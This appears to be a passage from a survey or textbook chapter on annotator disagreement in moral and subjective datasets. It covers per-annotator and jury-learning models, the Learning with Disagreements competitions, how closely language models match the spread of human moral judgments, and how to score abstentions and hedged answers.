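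The label doesn't record who was on which side, either, so it can't be used to check whether the same people agree with each other across cases. To look for such patterns, Lourie and colleagues gave 20 pairs of actions to 1,000 extra crowd workers and fitted a model to explain their answers by a few underlying traits, but the traits explained very little. People's moral outlooks may be too complicated for such a model, or the random pairings may have led many workers to choose almost arbitrarily.

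Keeping track of which annotator gave each answer can help even when the goal is only to predict the distribution of answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict soft labels for irony, sarcasm and two other language tasks. The three best systems all predicted each annotator's answer and then combined the predictions into a distribution. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test the systems on new annotators. *Learning Moral Diversity* reports that its annotator-specific model of moral values did not generalise well to aggregated labels, and that the model needs information about the annotator that most applications don't have.

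## Modelling individual annotators instead of one crowd

A soft label for the cancelled move shows that two in five annotators excused the speaker, but not which ones. If the dataset also keeps each annotator's answers, a model can learn that one annotator forgives broken promises when family is involved and another rarely does. It can then predict how each would judge a new case.

### Perspectivism

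This approach belongs to perspectivism, a programme to preserve human label variation in datasets and models. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish a weak and a strong form. Weak perspectivists collect many answers per item but usually still reduce them to one label. Strong perspectivists keep all the answers through training and testing, so the model no longer has a single target label. By this definition, even a dataset maker who asks five people about the cancelled move and publishes only "wrong" is arguably a weak perspectivist. Usage has since shifted. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), "weak" means preserving every answer, and "strong" means also using the disagreement in training and evaluation.

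Basile and colleagues want to stop models from presenting the majority's opinion as objective advice. They recommend recruiting annotators with varied backgrounds, at least 12 for a yes-or-no question, and recording how confident each one was. They acknowledge that this costs more, that standard methods can't use the extra answers, and that models are harder to evaluate without an agreed answer. Dawid and Skene's model also describes annotators individually, but only to estimate the one true answer that each question is assumed to have.

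Developers usually train a model on majority labels. Basile and colleagues left open whether they would do better to predict each annotator's answer and then take a vote over the predictions.

### One output per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) tested this second approach in *Dealing with Disagreements*. A shared language model turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, and a small classifier for each annotator predicts that person's answer from the list. Everyone's answers train the shared model, but each classifier learns only from its own annotator's answers. The final label is the majority vote of all the predicted answers, including those for people who never saw the text.

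They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had judged whether posts were hate speech, with about three answers per post. F1 here runs from 0 to 100:

| Method | F1 on majority labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Train on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| Separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model, one output per annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

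The shared model predicted majority labels better than a model trained on those labels. One possible reason is that different annotators judged similar posts. If strict annotators happen to judge one post and lenient annotators another, two posts with the same insult get different majority labels, even though each annotator was consistent. The separate models did badly because some annotators had labelled few posts.

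The spread of the predicted answers also tracked real disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's confidence did. A developer could use this spread to send divisive posts to a human moderator.

The improvement in F1 is less dependable. On Reddit comments that 82 people had labelled for six emotions, the shared model scored higher than majority training on only two. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues dropped the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, it scored higher on four, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

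### Describing each annotator with numbers

A separate output for each person becomes unwieldy with thousands of annotators. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, instead feed the model a description of the annotator along with the text. The description is an embedding, a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training. They tried two kinds:

- An annotator embedding is a separate list for each person.
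- An annotation embedding starts with a list for each possible answer and averages the lists for the answers that the person gave to other items. Someone who often answers "wrong" ends up near the list for "wrong".

The model weights the embedding according to the text, adds it to the text's representation, and predicts one person's answer. The method doesn't produce a final decision, so anyone who needs one has to combine the predictions.

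Deng and colleagues improved predictions on six of eight datasets. In one comparison, accuracy on individual people's emotion labels rose from 63.0% to 70.0%. Adding just the annotator's ID number to the text lowered accuracy to 60.9%.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes a compromise of grouping annotators who tend to agree and training one output per group. It reports better results than either majority labels or individual models. Grouping makes up for having few answers from each person, though someone with unusual views may end up in a group that doesn't share them.

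### Letting the user pick a jury

If a system predicts everyone's answer and then takes a vote, the result still depends on who happened to annotate the data. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person deploying the system decide whose votes count. They used 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4, and had stated their race, gender, politics and other traits. A decision takes four steps:

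1. The user describes the members of a jury, by default 12 people. They might ask for six women and six men, or name particular annotators.
2. The system draws annotators who fit and predicts each one's rating of the new comment. It uses the text, the person's groups and what it has learned from the person's own past ratings.
3. It averages the jurors' ratings, or takes a majority vote if the question is yes-or-no.
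4. It repeats this with 100 juries that fit the same description and returns the verdict of the median jury.

The choice of jury can decide a contested case. Suppose that 80% of religious annotators and 30% of the others would condemn the cancelled move. A typical jury of 12 with two religious members would cast five votes for "wrong", while one with six would cast seven. But only 53% of juries with six religious members would have a majority for "wrong", and a quarter would tie. The system reports how often the juries disagree, so the user could see that the second verdict is uncertain.

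Gordon and colleagues' jury learning model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier and 0.81 for a version of their model that was given only annotators' groups. The standard classifier did worst for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data implied, and they changed about 14% of the classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that people disagreed about. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user could also fill a jury with racists. They propose that organisations publish the make-up of their juries, which would at least let people object.

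### Twenty-three annotators and 35,108 tweets

The closest test on moral material is *Learning Moral Diversity*, from June 2026. It uses a collection of 35,108 tweets on seven topics. Twenty-three trained annotators had marked which of five moral values (authority, care, fairness, loyalty or purity) each tweet expressed. They did not judge whether anyone had acted wrongly. Each tweet had three to eight sets of labels, usually three or four.

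For each value, the model predicts whether a given annotator would see the virtue (such as care), the vice (such as harm) or neither. It starts with BERT, which gives each of the three answers a score based on the text. An extra "annotator layer" then adjusts for the person. In the simpler version, the layer just adds three numbers:

adjusted scores = scores from the text + the annotator's three biases

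For example, a tweet might score 0 for care, 1 for harm and 1.5 for neither, which softmax turns into probabilities of 12%, 33% and 55%. Adding an annotator's biases of 0, +1 and −0.5 to these scores changes the probabilities to 9%, 67% and 24%, so the model predicts that this person will see harm. The fuller version gives each annotator a separate set of weights for the text's features, so it can also represent two people reacting differently to the same kind of content.

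The table gives BERT's macro F1 score for predicting individual answers, and the points that each version of the layer added:

| Value | BERT alone | Added by biases | Added by full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | +6.4 | +16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | +7.3 | +14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | +2.2 | +7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | +2.8 | +7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | +1.4 | +5.2 |

The full layer raised the average score from 62.6 to 72.8. It helped most with purity and authority, two of the three values on which annotators agreed least. The biases also varied from value to value. Two annotators who both tended to see harm had opposite tendencies on fairness, so a single measure of strictness wouldn't describe them.

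Some of the improvement may have little to do with annotators' moral outlook. Replacing the learned biases with a count of how often each person used each label worked about as well. Some groups of annotators labelled no tweets in common, so an annotator's identity may also give the model a clue about a tweet's topic.

The researchers also tested how well the model predicted one aggregated label per tweet, by averaging its predictions for all 23 annotators. The full layer, which had been best at predicting individuals, did substantially worse on this task than plain BERT trained on aggregated labels. The simpler version did about as well as BERT.

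*Learning Moral Diversity* concludes that a high score on aggregated labels can hide how much people vary. This would happen if every item split three to two, since a model that matched every majority label would score 100% but agree with only 60% of the annotators' answers. But the full layer's drop is weak evidence for this conclusion, because averaging over everyone required the model to guess how people would label topics they had never seen. The researchers themselves give this as a reason for the drop.

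### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

A series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements lets researchers compare such methods on the same data. The first, in 2021, covered six datasets, including images, and only one task was clearly subjective. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes the second, which used only subjective tasks, such as detecting hate speech. The paper justifies this choice by calling training with aggregated labels "obviously inappropriate" for such tasks.

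In the 2025 edition, Leonardelli and colleagues asked teams to predict each item's soft label, each annotator's answer, or both. None of the four datasets contains moral verdicts. For soft labels with a few categories, the score was the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and true shares. If the true split is 0.6 and 0.4 and a system predicts 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. For rating scales, the score was the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the ratings are. If the true rating is 5, predicting 4 gives a smaller distance than predicting 1.

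For individual answers, the score was the error rate or, on rating scales, the average distance from the true rating as a share of the scale:

| Task | Items | Annotators | Lowest error | Error when always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 7,036 | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 18,778 | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 500 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
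| Does one sentence imply another? | 500 | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL came first overall at predicting both soft labels and individual answers. It uses a large language model trained on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then on each competition dataset. The prompt for each prediction includes as many of that annotator's earlier answers as possible. The runner-up, DeMeVa, also gave a language model ten examples of each annotator's answers. The third-place system, twinhter, uses the much smaller BERT and treats each text-annotator pair as a separate training example. It beat the large language models at predicting individual answers on both datasets with four annotators.

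The best systems did far better than the constant answer when the same four people had labelled every item. Those people had also explained their labels, and the leading systems used the explanations. On irony, only Opt-ICL was significantly better than the constant answer. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of annotators made the irony task harder, but the sarcasm data had even more annotators, with fewer answers from each, and systems improved more on the constant answer there. The irony data also covered nine languages, which may have added to the difficulty.

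### Steering a model towards chosen values

A user could also skip the annotators and state which values a model should favour. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, built a system that picks the response closest to a chosen moral profile. The user sets a target from 0 to 1 for one or more of six values, such as loyalty 1 and care 0.5. A language model reads five similar examples and scores every available response on each value. The system then picks the response with the smallest distance from the target:

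distance = √[(loyalty score − 1)² + (care score − 0.5)²]

A response that scored 0.8 for loyalty and 0.5 for care would be 0.2 away. One that scored 0.5 and 0.7 would be about 0.54 away, so the system would choose the first.

On 336 Reddit questions with chatbot responses, the system picked the right response about 55% to 59% of the time, only modestly better than guessing. When the model chose based on a description of the target in the prompt, it was right about 50% to 55% of the time. Using a much larger language model raised the system's accuracy on the moral questions only from 58.1% to 58.9%, though it helped much more on a separate test of qualities such as helpfulness.

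The labels may be part of the problem. Three annotators had judged each response. For each value, Adams and colleagues scored each annotator's judgment +1 if the annotator thought the response agreed with a moral rule involving that value, −1 if it disagreed and 0 if the value was irrelevant, then added the three scores. If one annotator gives +1, another −1 and the third 0, the total is 0, the same as if all three considered the value irrelevant. Adding the scores therefore hides disagreement about what the values imply, even though the system is meant to serve people with different values.

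### The people who are hardest to predict

The most serious objection to modelling individuals is that it may predict dissenters poorly, though they are the people it is meant to help. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 datasets, including two from Social Chemistry 101. The more often an annotator disagreed with others, the worse the algorithms predicted that person's answers. This makes sense because a model predicts a person's missing answers from those of similar people, and a dissenter has few similar people. But careless annotators also disagree with others often, and their random clicks can't be predicted, so some of the extra error is unavoidable.

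Crowd workers may label only a few dozen items each, but Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant sign that algorithms did worse on people who had labelled less. Still, the emotion results of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that the amount of data can matter when every annotator has a separate output. Information about the annotators themselves is also often missing. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 survey in which only a few of the datasets with individual answers reported anything about who the annotators were, though researchers have released more such datasets since.

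### Demographics, stereotypes and privacy

Facts such as age and gender are mostly a poor substitute for a person's past answers. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), training language models on people's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of their individual judgments, while training on their own answers helped by a relatively large margin. Demographics also made a negligible difference to Opt-ICL, although another team in the competition did benefit from using nationality and ethnicity. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on hate speech in which race helped predict disagreement but gender and education didn't. People's use of social media and their opinion of online toxicity were also useful.

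Filling jury seats by race or gender risks stereotyping because it treats each group as if it had one opinion. Gordon and colleagues reduce this risk by predicting each individual's answers and showing how much the members of each group differ. A user who wants a jury with a particular outlook would still do better to select people by their past answers than by their demographics.

But past answers are sensitive too. A model that predicts how an annotator would judge abortion or infidelity contains private information about them, and removing their name may not protect them if someone can match the records with other data. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn that this danger is greater when there are few annotators, and recommend publishing individual answers only in anonymised form and with consent. Fleisig and colleagues add that collecting more answers from minority groups burdens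 those groups, who may get nothing in return. Both problems would be easier to manage if models needed few answers per person, and Lowmanstone and colleagues found tentative evidence that few may be enough.

### A decision at the end

A moderator has to remove a comment or leave it up, so someone eventually has to combine the predictions. Late aggregation therefore still requires a voting rule, and a vote among predicted annotators can produce the same contradictions between related cases as a vote among real ones. But a developer can change the rule, or whose votes count, without collecting new data, so a hospital and a school could use the same predictions with different juries.

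A company could also use this flexibility as an excuse, blaming an unpopular decision on its simulated jury even though it chose the jurors and none of them saw the case. Gordon and colleagues insist that the organisation remains responsible.

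## Scoring language models on contested cases

People who want moral advice from an AI usually ask a general-purpose chatbot, not a classifier trained on annotators' answers. Researchers can compare the chatbot's verdicts with either gold labels or the spread of people's judgments, and on contested cases the two comparisons can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Matching the majority or matching the split

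Suppose 60% of a population thinks the cancelled move was wrong, and a researcher asks three models about the case many times. One always answers "wrong", one answers "wrong" 60% of the time, and one answers at random.

| | Always "wrong" | "Wrong" 60% of the time | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the gold label | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Matches a randomly chosen person | 60% | 52% | 50% |
| Total variation distance from the population | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

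Total variation distance is half the Manhattan distance used in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here P(y) is the share of people who give answer y, and Q(y) is the share of the model's answers that are y. For the model that always answers "wrong", the distance is ½ × (|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.4. A distance of 0 means the shares match, and 1 means people and the model have no answers in common. With only two possible answers, the distance is the gap between people's share of "wrong" answers and the model's.

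Suppose 60% of people judge an action wrong, so its gold label is "wrong". A model that answers "wrong" 60% of the time reflects the population but scores only 60% against the label, while a model that always answers "wrong" scores 100%. Scoring against individual judgments also favors the second model. It agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while the first model agrees 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A developer who selects for agreement will therefore end up with a model that always sides with the majority.

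By total variation distance, the random model is much closer to the population than the model that always picks the majority answer, even though the random model needs no moral knowledge. The random model is closer on any two-answer item where the majority is smaller than 75%.

A small distance can also hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give two invented examples in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. If people split 70/20/10 among three answers and a model splits 70/30/0, the distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose A, a model that swaps the two groups' percentages still matches the overall 50/50 split exactly.

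### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo and colleagues compared ten language models with users of the forum behind Scruples. After rewriting and filtering the posts, they had 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments. For each human judgment of a dilemma, they asked each model once whether the main actor's behaviour was acceptable, and why. They also pooled answers from different models into a "council".

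The gap is the difference between the share of people and the share of model answers that found the behaviour acceptable. The first two rows below are the published results, and the other three are calculations for comparison:

| | Average gap, all dilemmas | Average gap, most divided dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Best single models | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Council of models | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Always giving the majority's verdict | about 0.25 | about 0.45 |
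| Always estimating 50% | about 0.25 | about 0.05 |
| Perfect match, with 32 answers per dilemma | about 0.08 | about 0.10 |

The best single models were OpenAI's, and an appendix gives one of them, o1, a slightly lower gap of 0.23. Models came close to people when more than 90% of users agreed, and did worse as agreement fell. On an evenly divided dilemma, a gap of 0.34 means a model gave the same verdict about 84% of the time. Telling the models to answer as Reddit users of various ages and genders didn't close the gap.

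The calculated rows depend on the dataset's make-up. It has about 324 dilemmas in each of five bands of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so the average majority is about 75%. A program that always estimated 50% would be off by about 0.25 on average, and so would one that always gave the majority's verdict. The overall average error therefore can't distinguish a good predictor of majority opinion from a constant guess of 50%, and the best single models did no better than either.

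Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, correct for this by comparing each model with a uniform guess:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / uniform guess's distance from people)

A perfect match scores 100, and a model no better than the uniform guess scores 0. On the Moral Dilemma Dataset, the best single models would score about 0 and the council about 12. The models did far better than a uniform guess where people agreed, so their answers do carry some information about moral opinion. They lost that advantage on divided cases by repeating one verdict.

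### How much of the gap is sampling noise

The dilemmas have an average of 32 human judgments each (51,776 / 1,618). Even if people and a model both had an underlying 50/50 split, two samples of 32 answers would rarely match exactly. The standard deviation of the difference is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 32) = 0.125, and the average absolute difference is about 0.8 times that, so a perfect model would still show an average gap of about 0.10 on evenly divided dilemmas.

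Noise can't explain most of the 0.34, however. Sampling error inflates the measured gap mainly when a model's underlying share is close to people's. When the two shares are far apart, it makes the gap too large about as often as too small.

The measured gap also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. When Russo and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, GPT-4o mini's average gap fell from 0.34 to 0.25 and the council's fell from 0.29 to 0.22. The higher temperature made the models' answers more varied without changing what the models had learned about morality.

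### People and models judged different texts

The forum users judged the original posts, while the language models judged versions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to remove the forum's style. The models judged rewritten posts because they sided too often with the narrator on the originals. On the original posts, their KL divergence from people's judgments was 0.12 when more than 90% of users supported the narrator, but over 0.35 when more than 90% condemned the narrator. After rewriting, these figures were 0.12 and 0.14.

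To check the rewrites, Russo and colleagues had one group of people read the originals and another read the new versions. Both groups answered questions about the plot, such as who the narrator was and what the dispute was about. Between 86% and 92% of answers about the rewrites matched the usual answer about the originals. But neither group was asked for a moral verdict, so the test can't show whether the rewriting changed people's judgments.

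Rewriting a dilemma can change a model's judgment. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum. Small changes, such as adding an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's language, changed 24.3%.

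A rewrite can also make it unclear whose behaviour is being judged. In one published example, a 20-year-old supervisor files a disciplinary report against her 16-year-old sister, a new cashier, who then involves the family. The instructions refer to "the main actor", which could be either sister. If forum users judged one and a model judged the other, their verdicts could differ without any moral disagreement.

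To reduce the chance that models had memorised the discussions, Russo and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini three times whether each rewrite still resembled a forum post, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. The remaining dilemmas may therefore be less typical of what people post on the forum.

They also kept only two of the forum's five verdicts, "the author is in the wrong" and "the other person is in the wrong". They report that these account for 98.6% of comments, though the other three verdicts made up about 16% in the older Scruples sample. Dropping "nobody is in the wrong" can make a case look more divided than it is. If ten users blame the author, ten blame the other person and ten blame nobody, the dataset shows an even split, although two thirds of them found the author's behaviour acceptable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept all five verdicts and found that models changed their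 verdicts most often on cases where they had first answered "nobody is in the wrong".

### A narrower range of reasons

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons behind the verdicts. They used a language model to extract the values in each explanation, then worked with five human annotators to group 3,783 different expressions into 60 values, such as honesty and privacy. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

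Humans and models shared nine of their top ten values, so the models mostly appealed to familiar considerations but neglected less common ones. Part of the difference is unsurprising, because about 32 people explained each dilemma, while each model's explanations all came from that one model. On ETHICS items, Machidon and colleagues likewise found that even the models that best matched the majority labels gave moral grounds that differed systematically from those of the human annotators.

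Russo and colleagues developed Dynamic Moral Profiling to make the models' answers more varied. For each topic, such as family or work, they estimated how often people appeal to each of the 60 values. They then drew a random profile of a few values, weighted by importance, and told the model to judge the dilemma by that profile. They drew a new profile for each answer, which produced a spread of verdicts. The profiles contained no information about how people had judged the particular dilemma.

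The average gap fell from 22 percentage points with the council to 8, a reported 64.3% improvement. The share of the ten most common values in the models' explanations fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. On 300 new dilemmas, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, so the method also works on data that wasn't used to develop it. Profiles based on the six broad values of moral foundations theory, sampled in the same way, didn't help, which suggests that the improvement comes from more than varying the prompt.

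Still, the result looks a little too good. With 32 answers per dilemma, even a perfect match would show an overall gap of about 8 points, which is the gap reported. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5, although sampling noise alone should produce about 10. Pooling several runs could reduce the noise, but the paper doesn't describe doing this for the comparison. The method is also sensitive to a setting that controls how much the value profiles vary by topic. Halving or doubling that setting raised the overall gap to 12 to 14 points.

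### Three ways to obtain a model's distribution

Russo and colleagues sampled each model repeatedly and counted its verdicts. A researcher can instead read the model's token probabilities, which show how likely it is to begin its answer with each option, such as "A" or "B". This requires asking the question only once, but not every company makes the probabilities available. The researcher can also ask the model for an estimate, with a question such as "What percentage of people would say this was wrong?"

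These methods can give very different results for the same model. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five models to reproduce various groups' answers to surveys about politics, culture and books. They also tried a variant of sampling in which the model writes out 30 answers in a row.

| Method | Average distance from people's answers |
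|---|---|
| Asking for an estimate | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| 30 answers in a row | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| Uniform guess | 0.36 |

GPT-4 was much better than a uniform guess when it gave an estimate (0.23) and much worse when the researchers read its token probabilities (0.55). Writing out 30 answers is at a disadvantage partly because the sample is small, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115.

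Repeated sampling has a similar problem. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A all 200 times, though it could state the 70/30 split correctly. Stating the split was easy because the prompt contained it, so their test on 100 opinion-survey questions is more informative. When GPT-4o estimated the public's answers, its average distance from the survey results was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people.

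Jang and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, makes this worse. Hu and colleagues found that tuned models predicted people's answers better than raw models did where people agreed, but worse where opinion was most divided. But they asked the tuned models for estimates and read token probabilities from the raw ones, so their comparison mixes the effect of training with that of the method.

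Asking a model to estimate how annotators split isn't always better than sampling its answers repeatedly. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared the two methods on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot responses. Estimates came closer to the annotators' split, while sampling was better at identifying the majority label. This is partly because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, which encourages the same answer every time. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models did better with estimates, but models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do better with sampling.

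A model's estimate of how people divide shows how well it can predict public opinion, whereas repeated sampling shows the verdicts it gives when asked. A model could predict a 60/40 split on the cancelled move and still answer "wrong" every time. The gaps in the Moral Dilemma Dataset therefore don't show that models can't predict the disagreement.

### Whether an adviser should mirror the public

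In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. This is a sensible goal for simulating people. A researcher testing a survey on a model, for example, wants about 40% of the simulated respondents to excuse the cancelled move if 40% of real ones would.

Matching the split in human judgments is a poor goal for a chatbot that advises one person at a time. If the chatbot mirrored a 60/40 split, chance would decide whether a user heard that cancelling was wrong or that it was fine, and the user wouldn't learn from either answer that people disagree. The speaker and the friend could ask separately and get opposite verdicts. If 5% of people approved of some cruelty, the chatbot would endorse it to one user in twenty.

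Sorensen and colleagues recognise that proportional answers can include harmful ones and suggest ruling out unreasonable answers first. They also point out that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the distribution of opinion can reflect social inequalities and changes over time.

A serious argument against always giving the same verdict is that a chatbot with a fixed opinion can influence millions of people, far more than a friend with the same opinion could. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 25 models for advice on 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Where people were evenly divided, an average of more than 91% of a model's 20 answers recommended the same action, compared with about 59%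 for random answers. Models from different companies also agreed with one another more than 83% of the time, so switching chatbots would seldom give a user a different view.

Taubenfeld and colleagues instructed the models to recommend a single action, so these results apply to users who insist on a clear answer. They treat the comparison with people as a way to detect uniform advice and don't argue that a chatbot should draw its advice at random from public opinion.

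A better approach is to describe the disagreement to every user in the same way. A chatbot could tell everyone who asks about the cancelled move that most people would probably think it was wrong but many would excuse it, and give the main reasons on each side. Users could then weigh the reasons themselves. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly argues that conflicts of values should be visible in the conversation. Matching a distribution across separate conversations doesn't ensure that.

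Russo and colleagues tested something similar by combining several value profiles into one explanation. A hundred people each compared these explanations with ordinary ones on five dilemmas. They rated the combined explanations as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) and as about equally clear. They preferred the combined explanations overall in only 51.6% of the 500 comparisons, which could easily be chance, although the paper reports the preference as statistically significant.

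Repeated sampling would score this kind of advice badly. If a scorer reduced every answer about the cancelled move to "wrong", the distance would be 0.4, even though each answer described the disagreement correctly. A better test for a chatbot that gives advice is whether its estimates of public opinion are accurate and its answers stay consistent when users rephrase the question. The estimates in the survey experiments were still off by more than 0.2 on average, so a chatbot should say "many people would disagree" rather than give a precise percentage, unless it has data on the question.

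## Scoring hedged answers, abstentions and "it depends"

When asked about the cancelled move, a chatbot may reply that many people would excuse it, or that it depends on whether the friend minded. Most moral datasets have no label for such replies, although forum users in Scruples could at least ask for more information. Evaluators must exclude these replies, count them as wrong or convert them into verdicts, and the choice can affect which model scores highest.

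### Five replies that aren't plain verdicts

| Reply | Example | Can it be correct on a contested item? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't judge that." | No, because it makes no claim |
| Request for facts | "Did your friend have other helpers?" | Only if a missing fact would change the verdict |
| Conditional verdict | "Wrong, unless your friend agreed to it." | Only if the condition is open and matters |
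| Statement of disagreement | "People would disagree about this." | Yes, as a claim about opinion |
| Low-confidence verdict | "Probably wrong, but I'm not sure." | As much as any other verdict |

A refusal may be the best response, for instance when any answer would help someone do harm. But it is a mistake to give it the same credit as an informative reply.

A scorer could test the conditional verdict by showing annotators two versions of the story, one in which the friend agreed and one in which he didn't. If they still split on both versions, as annotators often did when Shafiei and colleagues supplied missing facts, asking for more facts does not resolve the disagreement.

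People disagree about every contested item by definition, and pointing this out doesn't tell the person asking whether the act was wrong. A low-confidence verdict does, and a scorer can check the stated confidence over many items. About 60% of the verdicts a model gives with 60% confidence should match the labels.

### One test, three scores

Suppose two models take a test of ten items. Model A answers all ten and gets seven right. Model B answers five, all correctly, and abstains on the rest.

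| Treatment of abstentions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 7/10 = 70% | 5/5 = 100% |
| Counted as wrong | 7/10 = 70% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Half credit | 7/10 = 70% | 7.5/10 = 75% |

Model B wins under two of these rules and loses under the other. The models tie if each abstention earns 0.4 of a point.

If abstentions are excluded, a model is scored only on the items it answers, so one that answers only the easiest item can score 100%. Counting abstentions as wrong rewards guessing, because a model that guessed at random on five hard items with two possible answers each would expect to get 2.5 of them right. Half credit for an abstention equals the expected score from a random guess between two answers, so on average a model neither gains nor loses by abstaining instead of guessing.

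I think it's more useful to report how many items each model answered and compare the models on the items they both answered. If Model A also got Model B's five items right, it got only two of the other five right, fewer than coin flips would get on average. Its 70% would then be no evidence that it predicts the labels better than Model B.

### When abstaining pays

A scorer can also penalise mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and an abstention earns 0. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, then:

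expected score from answering = p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero:

p − c + pc > 0, so p(1 + c) > c, so p > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty, the threshold is zero and a model should always answer. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. On a yes-or-no item, the more likely answer has a probability of at least 50%, so abstaining can improve the expected score only if the penalty is greater than 1.

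*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends choosing the threshold first and stating it in the instructions. For a threshold t, the penalty is t / (1 − t), which is the same rule rearranged. Without a stated threshold, one model may score worse than another because its developers made it more cautious. Many common benchmarks give "I don't know" no credit, which makes guessing the best policy.

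Models may not follow a stated confidence threshold exactly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B tended to abstain when its confidence was low, but without instructions it kept answering until that fell to about 39%. When told what threshold to use, it gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have. A penalised score therefore measures both how often a model is right and how well it follows the abstention rule.

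### Confidence when nobody agrees on the answer

In arithmetic, p is the probability that the answer is correct. For the cancelled move, it could be any of these:

- The probability that the dataset's label is "wrong".
- The probability that a randomly chosen person would answer "wrong".
- The probability that cancelling really was wrong.

Whether a model should answer or abstain can depend on whether it is scored against a panel's majority or one random person. Suppose 60% of a population would answer "wrong" and a model estimates this correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 2 and an abstention scores 0, the model should answer only when its chance of being correct is above 67%. A panel of five people has a 68% chance of producing the label "wrong", so a model scored against the panel's majority should, narrowly, answer. If the scorer instead uses one random person,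 the chance of a match is only 60% and the model should abstain.

With a panel of 101 people, the label is "wrong" 98% of the time. The model should then answer "wrong" with high confidence, although people are just as divided as before. Rewarding abstention therefore teaches a model to recognise unpredictable labels, which are more common when panels are small, rather than contested cases.

The labels provide no way to check the remaining kind of confidence, because someone may be 90% sure that an act is wrong while knowing that most people accept it.

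### MoralChoice

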